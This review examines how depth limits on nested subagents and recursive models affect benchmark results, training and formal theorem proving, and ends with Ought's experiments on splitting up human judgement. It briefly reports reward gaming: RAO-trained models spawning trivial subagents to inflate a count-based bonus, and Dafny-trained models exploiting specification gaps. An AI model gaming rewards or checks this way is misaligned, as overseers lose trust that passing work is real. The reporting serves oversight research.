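Yuan and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. In addition to their main setup, they tested depth limits of 1, 2 and 3 with two to six agents, including the root. All runs used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in August 2026, in Codex's scaffold. Their method, SAIGE, starts a subagent only where it predicts that the work will divide cleanly. They tested it on AgentIF-OneDay, which consists of everyday assistant tasks, and Deep Research Bench II, which consists of research report tasks. Both benchmarks score results out of 100 against lists of requirements.

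| Agents allowed | Everyday tasks: limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 | Research reports: limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | – | – | 51.2 | – | – |
| 3 | 69.3 | 67.9 | – | 55.0 | 54.1 | – |
| 4 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 52.2 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 52.9 | 52.1 | 50.9 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 49.1 |

A single agent scored 53.6 on the everyday tasks and 51.5 on the research reports. With four agents, one layer of subagents added 18 points on the everyday tasks, but allowing three layers removed nearly half of that gain. On the research reports, one layer added 3.7 points, but allowing three removed 3.0 of them.

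The results come without margins of error, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance. But a limit of 1 beat a limit of 2 in all eight comparisons with the same number of agents. If the limit made no difference, that would happen about one time in 256. The evidence that a third layer hurts is weaker, since going from 2 to 3 lowered the score in only four of six comparisons.

Agents also used more input tokens at deeper limits. With four agents, the everyday tasks used 185 million input tokens at a limit of 1 and 272 million at a limit of 3, or 47% more. The single agent had used 189 million, so adding the first layer of subagents did not increase input. On the research reports, input rose by 9% between limits of 1 and 3. Two other delegation methods that Yuan and colleagues tried also had their best balance of score and cost with four agents and a limit of 1.

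### Which tasks come apart

Yuan and colleagues explain these results by looking at which steps of a task depend on which others. They draw a link from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go worse without the earlier result. A link is a bridge edge if it is the only connection between two parts of the work. Suppose an agent in the security audit lists all the payment functions, and everything it does afterwards needs only that list. The link from the list to the later work is a bridge edge, and a subagent could take over from there with a short task message. If the later steps instead keep going back to files the agent read earlier, many links join the two parts and none is a bridge edge.

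Cutting every bridge in a task leaves one more piece than there were bridges. The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, so they fall into about four pieces, which fits the peak at four agents.

Coding tasks have fewer bridges, according to Yuan and colleagues, because each step tends to use the output of many earlier ones. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the single agent solved 76.7%, SAIGE 75.5% and three other delegation methods between 67% and 72%. On NL2Repo Bench, where agents write a whole Python library from a description, SAIGE was half a point ahead of the single agent, and the other methods were behind it. The results were similar with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, except that SAIGE was slightly behind the single agent on both benchmarks.

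In one failed run, a bad split left two agents stuck in a loop. The task was to build the game Doom for MIPS, a type of processor, so that it would run in a supplied simulator. The agents' plan left out the requirement that the build settings match the simulator's memory layout. The agent doing the build never learned the layout and kept adjusting settings that were not the problem, while the agent doing the testing kept rebuilding and waiting for a version that worked.

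The bridge account applies more to how many agents to use than to how deep to nest them. Once agents have cut every bridge, any further split must cut several links at once, at any depth. A task with fifty bridges could still fit under a depth limit of 1 if the root had fifty children and enough room for their reports. The account also works best in hindsight, because SAIGE has to guess the bridges while the work is under way. On the everyday tasks, its guesses had an F1 score of 0.66 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is best). False alarms seemed to do more damage than misses, since they create subagents that may wait for information that never arrives.

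### A second layer for recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's original work on recursive language models used a depth of 1 by default and left deeper recursion for later research. Their method stores a long text as a variable in a Python session, where the model writes code to search the text and call models on parts of it. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two open models and added a depth of 2. The harder task, OOLONG, requires the model to classify almost every entry in a long list and then answer a question about the totals. The easier task, S-NIAH, requires the model to find a single phrase hidden in irrelevant text.

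| Task and model | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% is weak evidence that one layer of recursion helps, because the gain may largely come from the model using the required answer format more often. When Wang inspected an early run in which DeepSeek scored zero without recursion, the model had found the answers but lost every point by writing long explanations instead of "Answer: number". Kimi K2 had no such problem at the start, and its score fell by 27 points with one layer of recursion.

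The evidence against a second layer is also weak. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions. The fall from 42.1% to 33.7% amounts to fewer than two questions, so it could easily be due to chance.

The delays are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question without recursion, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Token use fell from about 25,000 at depth 1 to 20,000 at depth 2, which Wang attributes to runs that crashed early or got stuck in slow loops. In one OOLONG run at depth 2, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes checking answers it already had. In an S-NIAH run that asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in the text, it ignored the text and gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics. That question may have been garbled, since Wang prints it as asking for the numbers "for unknown".

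Wang's two settings differ in the type of child as well as in depth, because the children are more than plain model calls only at depth 2. More capable children do not necessarily make results worse. On a larger sample of OOLONG questions, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* reports 81.4% for GPT-5 when each child is a full agent with tools, compared with a published 64.4% for GPT-5 as a recursive language model. The parent also had extra tools, so the children may not account for the whole gain. The depth limit stayed at 3 throughout, so these figures don't show the effect of the extra layers. The typical run needed only one of those layers, with a script that started many subagents in parallel.

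### Follow-up questions about scientific papers

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for unacknowledged weaknesses in a scientific paper. Five critics, each with a speciality such as methodology or fairness, raise concerns about the paper. For each concern, another model call defends the paper, and the critic revises or withdraws the concern. These original concerns are at depth 0. A moderator can follow up with a more specific concern, which is debated in the same way one level deeper. All the calls use Claude Opus 4.6.

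The researchers compared the system's concerns with weaknesses that reviewers and later papers had pointed out. Coverage is the share of these known weaknesses that the system includes among its top ten concerns. Precision is the share of the system's concerns that match a known weakness.

The first layer of follow-ups, tested in a version without the final review stage, raised coverage from 14.9% to 34.0% and precision from 21.4% to 34.6%, while the cost per paper rose from $1.35 to $2.15. The second layer, tested in the full system with the same model and prompts, raised coverage only from 36.1% to 37.4%. Precision fell from 40.3% to 22.1%, and the number of follow-up branches per paper rose from 5.2 to 14.8. The critics were splitting concerns that were already specific into narrow or overlapping ones.

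The harm is probably smaller than the drop in precision suggests. Each known weakness can count as a match only once, so a narrower version of a concern that has already matched counts as a miss. The researchers also reviewed 100 unmatched concerns from the system with one layer of follow-ups. They judged that 67 were valid but either too specific to match or missing from the recorded weaknesses, and that only 13 were factually wrong. If 67% of the unmatched concerns were valid at both depths, the share of all concerns that are valid would fall from about 80% to 74%, rather than from 40% to 22%. However, the researchers were judging their own system, and they did not check any concerns from the deeper version, where fewer of the unmatched concerns could well be valid. Even if most of them are valid, a reader has to get through many more concerns to learn very little that is new.

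### Where more layers helped

The clearest result in favour of depth comes from a simulated kitchen. In *RECAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o control a robot that makes a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato, which takes at least 23 actions. Their system, ReCAP, writes a list of subtasks and keeps breaking down the first one until it reaches a single action, such as one cut of a knife. After carrying out the action, it returns to the list and revises the remaining subtasks.

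| Levels allowed | Success |
|---|---|
| No limit | 80% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 2 | 0% |

The paper does not define whether the top task counts as a level, so three levels could mean a depth of 2 or 3 as counted here. Without a limit, the plans had an average depth of 3.4, and each run took about 75 model calls and cost $7.77. Limits of four or five levels truncated only the deepest plans. A limit of three also truncated typical plans, and success fell sharply.

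However, this was not a limit on subagents. The same model works through all levels of a ReCAP plan in order, within one shared context. In *Spine*'s terms, ReCAP splits the task without delegating it, and a coding agent at its depth limit can still do that.

The collapse also depends on what ReCAP does at the limit. At the lowest level allowed, the model has to turn a still-complicated subtask straight into actions. ReAct, a standard method in which a single agent alternates between thinking and acting, has no plan tree and did much better, making the same cheeseburger in six runs out of ten. So the task can be done without four levels, though ReCAP fails badly with fewer. A depth limit may therefore do the most damage to a system that was designed for deep trees and has no good way to finish a task at the lowest level.

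An earlier paper, *ADaPT* (2023), also found that success rose with each extra layer of task splitting. This held on all three of its benchmarks: household tasks in a text game, online shopping, and crafting items from recipes. In ADaPT, an agent first tries the whole task. If it fails, a planner splits the task, and agents try the parts. If an agent fails at a part, the planner splits that part again. The paper counts no splitting as a limit of 1, so its limits of 1, 2 and 3 are depths 0, 1 and 2 here.

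The gain did not carry over well to cooking tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who developed ReCAP, built their own version of ADaPT and ran it on ten recipes in which every action finishes instantly. It succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 38% for ReAct and 70% for ReCAP. On ten recipes where food takes time to cook, so the robot has to handle several jobs at the same time, ADaPT succeeded 14% of the time, ReAct 24% and ReCAP 53%. ADaPT gives each subtask its own context, and the researchers think too little of the overall plan reaches it. Their version may not have been as well tuned as the original, but the result suggests that nesting helps less when each layer works without the plan above it.

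### How deep agents go without a limit

Some systems let the model decide how deeply to divide a task. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) introduces one called DOLORES, which writes short programs that can call a model directly or start another copy of DOLORES on a subproblem. Across 14,148 runs with three open models on four question-answering and research benchmarks, the average maximum depth was 2.9, and it hardly varied between models. Only 12 runs went deeper than 10, and all of them finished.

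On this evidence, a cap of 10 would almost never matter, and the researchers recommend one for real use. A cap of 3 could interfere more often, because an average depth of 2.9 is consistent with many runs reaching 4 or 5. The researchers did not test how stopping those runs at a limit would affect scores. If the DOLORES average includes the root as a layer, it is only 1.9 on the count used here, and a cap of 3 would interfere less.

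The average depth also depends on how people taught the model to split tasks. The researchers wrote five to ten worked examples for each benchmark, and DOLORES imitated them. Without the examples, scores fell by about 70% on average. Replacing them with a written explanation of how to split tasks was slightly worse than giving no guidance. The depth DOLORES reaches therefore partly reflects the depth of its examples, and examples of audits might have produced much deeper trees.

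With its examples, DOLORES beat four other scaffolds in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. One task was to find what percentage of dice rolls in a set of game transcripts were fours. DOLORES split the text into eight episodes, gave each to a subagent, and added up the counts to get the right answer, 2%. A recursive language model searched the whole text for the digit 4 and answered 8%. DOLORES needed only one layer of subagents here, so its advantage came from where it split the task rather than from deeper nesting.

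### Why the results conflict

A higher depth limit lets agents delegate further but doesn't force them to. If they always chose well, raising the limit could lower their scores only by chance. Where scores fell by more than chance, the agents must have used extra layers that made their results worse. Any explanation has to cover why the layers weren't needed and why the agents used them anyway.

Task structure explains the first part fairly well. Finding one phrase in a text doesn't require splitting the task, and even one layer of recursion made both of Wang's models worse at it. Counting entries in a list splits into many similar parts, which a single layer can hold. The everyday tasks had about four pieces, few enough for a root and three subagents. A recipe is more naturally nested. Making a burger includes preparing the lettuce, which includes slicing it, which takes three cuts. None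 of the experiments that found harm used a nested task like this, so they provide little evidence about the security audit, where payments divide into refunds and refunds into separate functions.

The SAIGE experiment used too few agents to show how well a full tree of 40 agents would do. Four agents can reach depth 3 only as a chain, in which each agent except the last has one child. Even six agents are one short of a full tree of depth 2 with two children per parent. When the total is fixed, a deeper limit adds no agents and only lets some of them be further from the root, so their results have to pass through more agents to reach it.

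But small pools can't explain all of the loss from extra layers. If they were the main cause, the loss should shrink as the pool grows. When the pool grew from four agents to six, the loss between limits of 1 and 3 shrank slightly on the everyday tasks, from 8.6 points to 7.3, but grew on the research reports, from 3.0 to 4.7. Tree-of-Concerns also had plenty of branches, since its second layer nearly tripled their number.

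Extra compute matters more when interpreting the positive results. The deeper SAIGE runs used more tokens and still scored lower, so a lack of compute does not explain their lower scores. In ADaPT, each extra layer gives the system another chance after a failure, so some of the gain may come from trying again. ReCAP cost about three times as much as ReAct on a set of household tasks. The comparisons of depth limits in ADaPT and ReCAP do not separate the value of nesting from the value of more attempts.

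The DOLORES paper tested whether extra tokens explained its scaffold's advantage, though it didn't vary the depth. DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens as the other scaffolds on average. The paper therefore compared it with a majority vote over repeated runs of the strongest competitor on each benchmark, using enough runs to match DOLORES's token use. Voting changed the competitors' scores by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DOLORES stayed ahead on all four benchmarks, though only by 0.009 on one of them. So good decomposition can raise scores more than repetition does, at least with a 32-billion-parameter model.

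The strength of the model probably matters too. ADaPT's best result on the household tasks used GPT-3.5, and ReCAP's main tests used GPT-4o. Stronger models can handle more of a task in one context, so they gain less from splitting it. Kimi K2 already did well on OOLONG without recursion, and adding it lowered performance. If model strength does matter, the older results in favour of depth would be a poor guide to current agents on tasks of the same size. On much larger tasks, current agents may still need the extra layers.

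Agents probably use layers they don't need because prompted models are poor judges of when to delegate. Wang's logs contain many repeated checks and redundant calls, and the critics in Tree-of-Concerns kept subdividing concerns that were already specific enough. Under the product law, each unnecessary agent also adds another chance of error. Models can delegate too little as well. In a few runs described in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, mostly on long texts, the parent lost points because it answered by itself when it should have started subagents.

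If poor judgement is the main problem, a depth limit is a crude remedy, because it removes useful layers along with useless ones. *LCM* reports no runaway delegation in tests that had no depth limit and relied instead on its rule that handovers must shrink, but that rule still permits pointless splits. ADaPT splits a task only after an agent has failed at it, which addresses pointless splits directly and may be why extra layers did no harm there. This requires the system to recognise failure, which is easy when a purchase doesn't go through but hard when an audit has missed a flaw. Gandhi and colleagues instead trained a model to decide when to delegate.

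## Agents trained to delegate, and subtasks a machine can check

Prompted models often start subagents they don't need, so we can't tell from their results whether extra layers are useless or only badly used. Training could help separate these possibilities. Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), a method from Gandhi and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to start subagents and what to ask of them.

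### One model at every node

In RAO, the same model with the same weights runs at every node of the task tree, so it learns to do tasks and to hand them out. Each agent gets its own reward:

R = s + λ × (average s of its children)

Here s measures how well an agent did its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of a delegation bonus. With λ = 0.4, an agent that fails its own task still earns a reward of about 0.27 if two of its three children succeed. The bonus helps models that rarely delegate at first. Gandhi and colleagues used it for one of their three main benchmarks and set λ to zero for the other two.

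Training runs each task eight times and compares each agent's reward with the average reward of the root agents in the other seven runs. If an agent's reward is above that average, training makes its choices more likely.

Most agents in a deep tree sit near the bottom, so the model would mainly learn from their small tasks. In a full tree of depth 3 with three children per agent, 27 of the 40 agents are in the lowest layer. RAO gives each depth the same total weight, so the root of this tree counts 27 times as much as an agent in the lowest layer. On medium-difficulty crafting tasks, a model trained for 100 steps with individual rewards and equal depth weights succeeded 89% of the time. Success was 75% without the equal weights, 79% when every subagent received the root's reward instead of its own, and 61% with neither individual rewards nor equal weights.

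The form of the bonus matters too. In one test, Gandhi and colleagues based it on the number of successful subagents instead of their success rate. The model learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks. The number of subagents and the time per training step grew out of control, and the success rate collapsed after step 40. With λ at 0.4, three trivial successes added 1.2 to the reward, more than the agent could get by doing its own task. A bonus based on success rate can't exceed 0.4, however many subagents the agent starts. A depth limit would not have stopped the growth, since it doesn't restrict how many subagents each agent can start.

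### Results against a single agent

| Task | Success or score, single | Recursive | Steps, single | Recursive | Seconds, single | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting, 8K context | 0% | 88% | – | – | – | – |
| Hard crafting, 256K context | 20% | 88% | 252 | 694 | 180 | 73 |
| OOLONG-Real | 0.20 | 0.32 | 7 | 62 | 13 | 175 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 5 | 121 | 13 | 233 |

The steps and times cover only tasks on which both agents had some success. Gandhi and colleagues trained both agents in each row from the same base model.

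The crafting tasks use invented recipes in the style of Minecraft. An agent has to make an item, and may first have to make its ingredients from other ingredients. Hard items need seven to nine levels of recipes, while the training tasks had four to six. Any of these tasks fits in a context of 256,000 tokens, so lack of space does not explain the single agent's 20%. The recursive agent took more steps but finished sooner, because 84% of its subagents ran in parallel.

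OOLONG-Real consists of questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The single agent was trained with a context of 32,000 tokens, while every transcript had at least 55,000, and it learned to search the transcripts for patterns instead of reading them. In the test, its context was large enough for the shortest transcripts, but it used only about 12,000 tokens in total on each of those. A single agent trained with more context might have done better.

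DeepDive questions require a chain of web searches, each dependent on the last. Only 1.6% of the subagents ran in parallel, and the recursive agent took 18 times as long. Its lead was eight questions out of 50, so some of it may be due to chance.

The advantage disappears on easy tasks. When the agents only had to find one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

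### How deep the trained agents went

On OOLONG-Real, nearly all successful runs used one layer of subagents, although the limit was two. The agent split the transcript into chunks and gave each one to a subagent.

On hard crafting tasks, the agents delegated to greater depths than the training limit of 6. Gandhi and colleagues allowed a depth of 12 in the test, and some runs reached 10. Successful runs generally went deeper when the recipes were deeper.

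On DeepDive, the recursive agent reached an average maximum depth of 2.9 on questions that both agents solved and 4 on questions that only it solved. The depth limit was also 4, so practically all of its runs on the second group reached the limit. A higher limit might have let the agent solve more questions, and a lower one would have forced it to solve the second group another way.

But agents may use more depth than they need. The instructions for the crafting tasks "highly recommended" delegating intermediate ingredients and suggested that subagents delegate further, which encourages one layer of agents per recipe level. Because all agents in a run share an inventory, a root agent limited to one layer of subagents could instead order the simplest ingredients first, then the items made from them, and so on up to the target. It would have to work out the whole recipe itself. A DeepDive root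 could likewise start one child per search and pass each answer to the next.

### What the comparison isolates

These experiments compare recursive agents with a single agent that cannot delegate, so they don't measure how much of the gain would remain with only one layer of delegation. The recursive model also has more to learn from in the same number of training steps, because each of the many smaller tasks in its run has its own reward, while the single agent gets one reward for a long run.

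The main results also compare agents that used different amounts of computation, but an appendix partly corrects for this. Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent up to 25 attempts at each crafting task and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked. It then solved 48% of hard tasks, using about twice as many steps as the recursive agent, which solved 88%. On OOLONG-Real, the single agent's best of 25 attempts averaged 0.29, while one recursive run averaged 0.32 with less than a third of the steps. Both comparisons favor the single agent, because a real user often can't undo a failed attempt or know which answer is best.

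There is no such test for DeepDive, where it would matter most. On questions both agents solved, the recursive agent took about 23 times as many steps as the single agent, which could have made many more attempts in that number of steps.

### The same method with a limit of three

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained RAO with a depth limit of 3, at most 20 steps per agent and about 10,000 tokens of context. They used the same 4-billion-parameter model and crafting environment, plus an "extreme" difficulty level.

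| System | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Recursive, prompted only | 27% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Recursive, trained with RAO | 89% | 70% | 3% |
| Recursive, trained with SERA | 98% | 79% | 6% |

The single agent in the table is the better of two that they trained. Its zero on hard tasks is weak evidence about depth. If it had the same 20 steps as every other agent, it had almost no chance of solving them, because Gandhi and colleagues' single agent needed 252 steps on the hard tasks it solved.

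The result for RAO is more useful. If the hard tasks match those of Gandhi and colleagues, an agent with only three layers below it can solve most recipes of seven to nine levels. The fall from 88% to 70% may be partly due to the lower limit, but the step budget and the training also differed. SERA, Lyu and colleagues' own method, recovered half of the difference under the same limit by changing only the training. The extreme tasks might need more layers, or they might be too hard for this small model.

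The prompted version's results support the idea that models have to learn to delegate. Averaged over all difficulties, letting the untrained model start subagents raised success by about three points, whereas RAO beat the best trained single agent by 36.

SERA addresses how to reward a subtask that has no answer key, a problem RAO leaves to an outside judge. Before a child starts, its parent writes a list of weighted success criteria. The list then stays fixed, and the same model later scores the child's work against it. On cooking tasks in a shared kitchen, where no program can check the subtasks, the scores worked no better than RAO's judge when the model had no training in writing criteria (51% success, against 52% for RAO). Lyu and colleagues then trained the model to write criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones, and success rose to 60%. The full method reached 65% and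 called the outside judge about a quarter as often as RAO.

The full method also rewards each delegation in a successful run according to the share of the tree's lowest agents that are below it. A root that passes its whole task to one child therefore gets full credit, because all the lowest agents are below that child.

### Learning recursion from worked searches

Yang and colleagues instead trained models to copy the steps of exact solvers. Their first task was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must determine whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to fix one value and call a child on the simplified puzzle. If the child finds no solution, the parent tries the opposite value. Ten successive guesses therefore create ten layers of calls.

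The model was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. It had trained only on easy and medium puzzles. The best results from ordinary prompted models, some far larger, were 88%, 65% and 53%. But those models weren't trained on these puzzles, and the experiment didn't test a fine-tuned model without recursion, so most of the gain could come from the training rather than the recursion.

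The second experiment was fairer. Three small models of equal size learned from the same solver's searches to decide who wins from a given position on a 4×4 Go board. One wrote all its work into a single transcript, one used the PENCIL method to erase finished work from its context, and one used recursion.

| Method | Whole search correct | Same, on longer searches than in training | Longest context, in tokens |
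|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 73% | 1% | 16,356 |
| PENCIL | 71% | 6% | 595 |
| Recursion | 92% | 39% | 54 |

In theory, an agent that erases finished work can match a few layers of recursion, but here the recursive model learned the search better. The gap is smaller by other measures. All three models named the right winner at least 96% of the time, but there are only two possible answers, so a faulty search can still reach the right one. When Yang and colleagues accepted any valid search that led to the right winner, the full-transcript model succeeded on 82% of positions, PENCIL on 91% and the recursive model on 97%.

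In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues measured how well such learning carries over to longer problems. They trained models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with one-digit answers, using runs of up to 595 tokens. On runs 1.5 to 2 times that long, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time and the full-transcript model 14%, little better than guessing a digit. In a separate test, the recursive model, trained to a recursion depth of 10, remained accurate at more than twice that depth.

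It did fall to 76% on the longest runs, those more than five times the training length. Yang and colleagues attribute this to single contexts that were longer than any in training. A depth limit could cause the same problem, because an agent at the limit has to finish a large subtask in one context, and a model trained without the limit may never have learned to do that.

### The missing comparison

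No published experiment appears to train a model to delegate and then measure how its performance changes as the depth limit falls. Gandhi and colleagues tested their crafting agent at a higher limit than in training but reported no results at a lower one. Lyu and colleagues gave all their recursive systems the same limit. Yuan and colleagues varied the limit, as did Zhang and colleagues with ReCAP, but neither group's models were trained to delegate. Other researchers have trained models to delegate through a single layer, without a deeper version for comparison.

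A good test would train separate copies of the same model with limits of 1, 3 and 6, then run each copy at all three limits with the same total number of steps. Lowering the limit only after training would probably exaggerate the cost, because the lowest agents would face subtasks that the model had always delegated. Training under each limit would give the model a chance to find another way to do the task, such as ordering ingredients from the bottom up.

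Existing results suggest that a depth limit of 1 would barely reduce performance on OOLONG-Real, where successful runs rarely went deeper. A large loss is most likely on hard crafting tasks with 8,000 tokens of context. A single agent with that much context solved only 17% of medium tasks, so children at depth 1 could not simply take over large parts of a recipe. Success would depend on whether the root could plan the whole recipe within its own context.

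### Splitting a proof into checked parts

Formal mathematics suits deep recursion best because a machine can check every subtask. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a program verifies each step and rejects any proof with a gap. A user can also leave a gap on purpose, marked with a placeholder, and have Lean check everything around it. Lean can therefore check whether a theorem has been split correctly before anyone has proved the parts.

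Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, used this feature to build a recursive prover at Apple and the University of California, San Diego. It works as follows:

1. A model specialised in Lean proofs makes four attempts at the theorem.
2. If they all fail, a general model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and turns it into a Lean outline with a placeholder for each subgoal.
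3. Lean checks that the subgoals together imply the theorem.
4. The specialised model makes four attempts at each subgoal. If these fail, the general model judges whether the subgoal is true and then tries to write a short proof.
5. Hilbert splits any remaining subgoals in the same way, down to the depth limit.

Step 3 catches splits that leave out something essential, the kind of mistake that is hardest to catch in the security audit. Lean can't determine whether a subgoal is true, so the outline may still depend on a false one. Hilbert then wastes computation searching for a proof, but Lean never accepts a false result. If the general model detects the false subgoal, Hilbert revises the outline.

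### Pass rates by depth

Varambally and colleagues tested different depth limits on the 244 test-set problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems for high-school students.

| Depth limit | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 98.7% |
| 5 (main experiment) | 99.2% |

Each problem counts for 0.4 percentage points, so going from two layers to five solved about two more problems. miniF2F has too few unsolved problems left to test what deeper trees might do on harder mathematics.

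Splitting accounts for only part of the jump from 75%. At a limit of 0, the specialised model works alone and makes only four attempts, but it reached 92.2% when given 8,192. Hilbert did better with fewer than 1,000 model calls on average for problems that needed splitting, but it also used Gemini and a search tool for known theorems.

When the researchers removed the general model's short proofs, Hilbert needed more layers of decomposition to perform as well. A more capable agent at the lowest layer can therefore reduce the depth needed, as the ReCAP results also suggested.

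PutnamBench, a set of 660 university competition problems, would be a better test of depth. Hilbert solved 70% of them with a depth limit of 5, but the experiment was so expensive that Varambally and colleagues ran only their strongest configuration, and only at that limit. When they replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open model, Hilbert solved 13%, about the same as the specialised model achieved without Hilbert, so five layers are of little use if the model cannot find good splits.

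Extra layers never lowered Hilbert's score on miniF2F, though they did lower scores in several experiments with prompted agents. Hilbert adds a layer only after its other methods have failed, and Lean then rejects any wrong proof. In the odds law, this means α is close to zero, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. An unnecessary layer uses time and tokens, and it can prevent a solution only if the budget runs out. The hardest miniF2F problems took more than 20 million tokens each.

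### Later provers

This may be why builders of theorem provers allow much deeper trees than builders of coding agents do. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), a prover partly modelled on Hilbert, has a default depth limit of 20, which is there only to prevent endless splitting.

*ProofEvolve* (2026) gives better evidence of the value of splitting because it holds the model and the computing budget fixed. On 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the full system solved an average of 32 over five runs, while the version without splitting solved 11. The loss was proportionally greater on the harder half, where the number fell from 10 to 2. But removing the step that repairs failed proofs reduced the overall total even more, to 9. Splitting helped most when the system could also repair and reuse the parts.

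Good splits also depend on the model. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) runs general models in a recursive scaffold, without special training, and solved 10 of 23 problems on the FormalQualBench benchmark. In a comparison on four of these problems, Anthropic's mid-sized model Sonnet solved all four, while the smaller Haiku solved the two short ones but did not finish the other two within 12 hours.

Training can also achieve much of this. Seed-Prover 1.5 belongs to a line of models trained on feedback from Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that it solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, compared with Hilbert's 70%.

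### What the checker leaves unchecked

Tan applied similar methods to software, where a proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input. A recursive scaffold modelled on Hilbert raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46% to 69%, though it also added a proof-revision step. On a larger set, the system used splitting and revision together to solve 7 of 42 tasks it had previously failed. Early results on a real cryptography library were weak.

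A checker can also approve a correct proof of the wrong statement. When Tan trained models to write verified programs in the language Dafny, the score rose from 2% to 58%, but some programs exploited gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their work using the checker's feedback, training raised the pass rate from 10% to 31%. In a deep tree, a wrong statement at the root could make the result useless even if every subproof is valid.

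The security audit has subtasks of both kinds. If an agent reports a way to make a payment without permission, another agent can try the attack on a test copy of the system. This works at any depth of delegation and doesn't require trusting the first agent. No such test exists for a report of "no flaws found." A formal proof could provide one, but someone would first have to define exactly what counts as permission. If that definition treats every logged-in user as genuine, the proof can succeed even though the weak login check lets an attacker in.

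## Experiments on splitting up judgement

Someone still has to judge the audit's report of "no flaws found". For an overseer who can't read all the code, judging it is about as hard as doing the audit. Splitting up the judgement might help too, if many people or models each judge a small piece and their verdicts can be combined into a judgement of the whole. Researchers have tried this since 2018 on film reviews, novels, exam questions and simulated attacks. One or two layers of judging usually helped, but the evidence for a third is mixed.

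### From splitting tasks to splitting evaluation

Ought, a nonprofit that tested the ideas behind amplification on people, began by splitting up the tasks themselves. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations (Ought, 2018). Nearly all the sessions used reading questions from the SAT, a US university entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds to work on one piece of a question and could pass subquestions to others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so most were unfinished when the session ended.

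Ought also passed programming puzzles along a chain of people who had ten minutes each. In 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, they solved four. Some participants couldn't have solved such puzzles alone, so splitting up the work did not cause every failure.

In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. It also argues that experts and trained models can often produce good answers already, but that a way to tell good answers from bad ones is still missing.

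In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters. Of two experts who had read the whole review, one gave an honest answer and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two rival answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way.

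These trees also grew too large. One had no verdict after more than two months, 42 subquestions, and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. Ought then had the two experts agree on one branch to dispute and accept each other's answers everywhere else. It had also hoped that participants would discover good questioning strategies by playing, but the strategies they found mostly worked only in this game. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

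### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's last experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was simpler. Ought staff read Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote one claim about each, either very likely true or very likely false. The writer then built an argument for the claim, and a second expert picked quotations against it.

At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims between the claim and the quotations, and judges assessed each step without seeing the others. At least four judges, from a pool of more than 60, assessed each step. A review could have about 5,000 characters, so nobody saw more than roughly an eighth of it. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed.

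| Depth | Claims judged correctly | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 of 51 (55%) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | 33 of 51 (65%) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 34 of 49 (69%) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Judges at depth 2 got just one more claim right than judges at depth 1, and Ought concludes that the results don't show whether the two depths differ. Ought also chose the pass mark for each depth separately after seeing the data. With a different pass mark, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%. The design should have favoured depth 2, because the staff chose claims that suited depth-2 arguments and some judges at that depth could read more text.

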